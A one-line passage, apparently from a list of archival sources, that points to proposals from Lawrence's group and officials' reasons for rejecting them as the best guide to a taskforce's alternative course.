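- *The proposals from Lawrence's group, with officials' reasons for rejecting them.* These would be the best guide to what the taskforce might have done instead.
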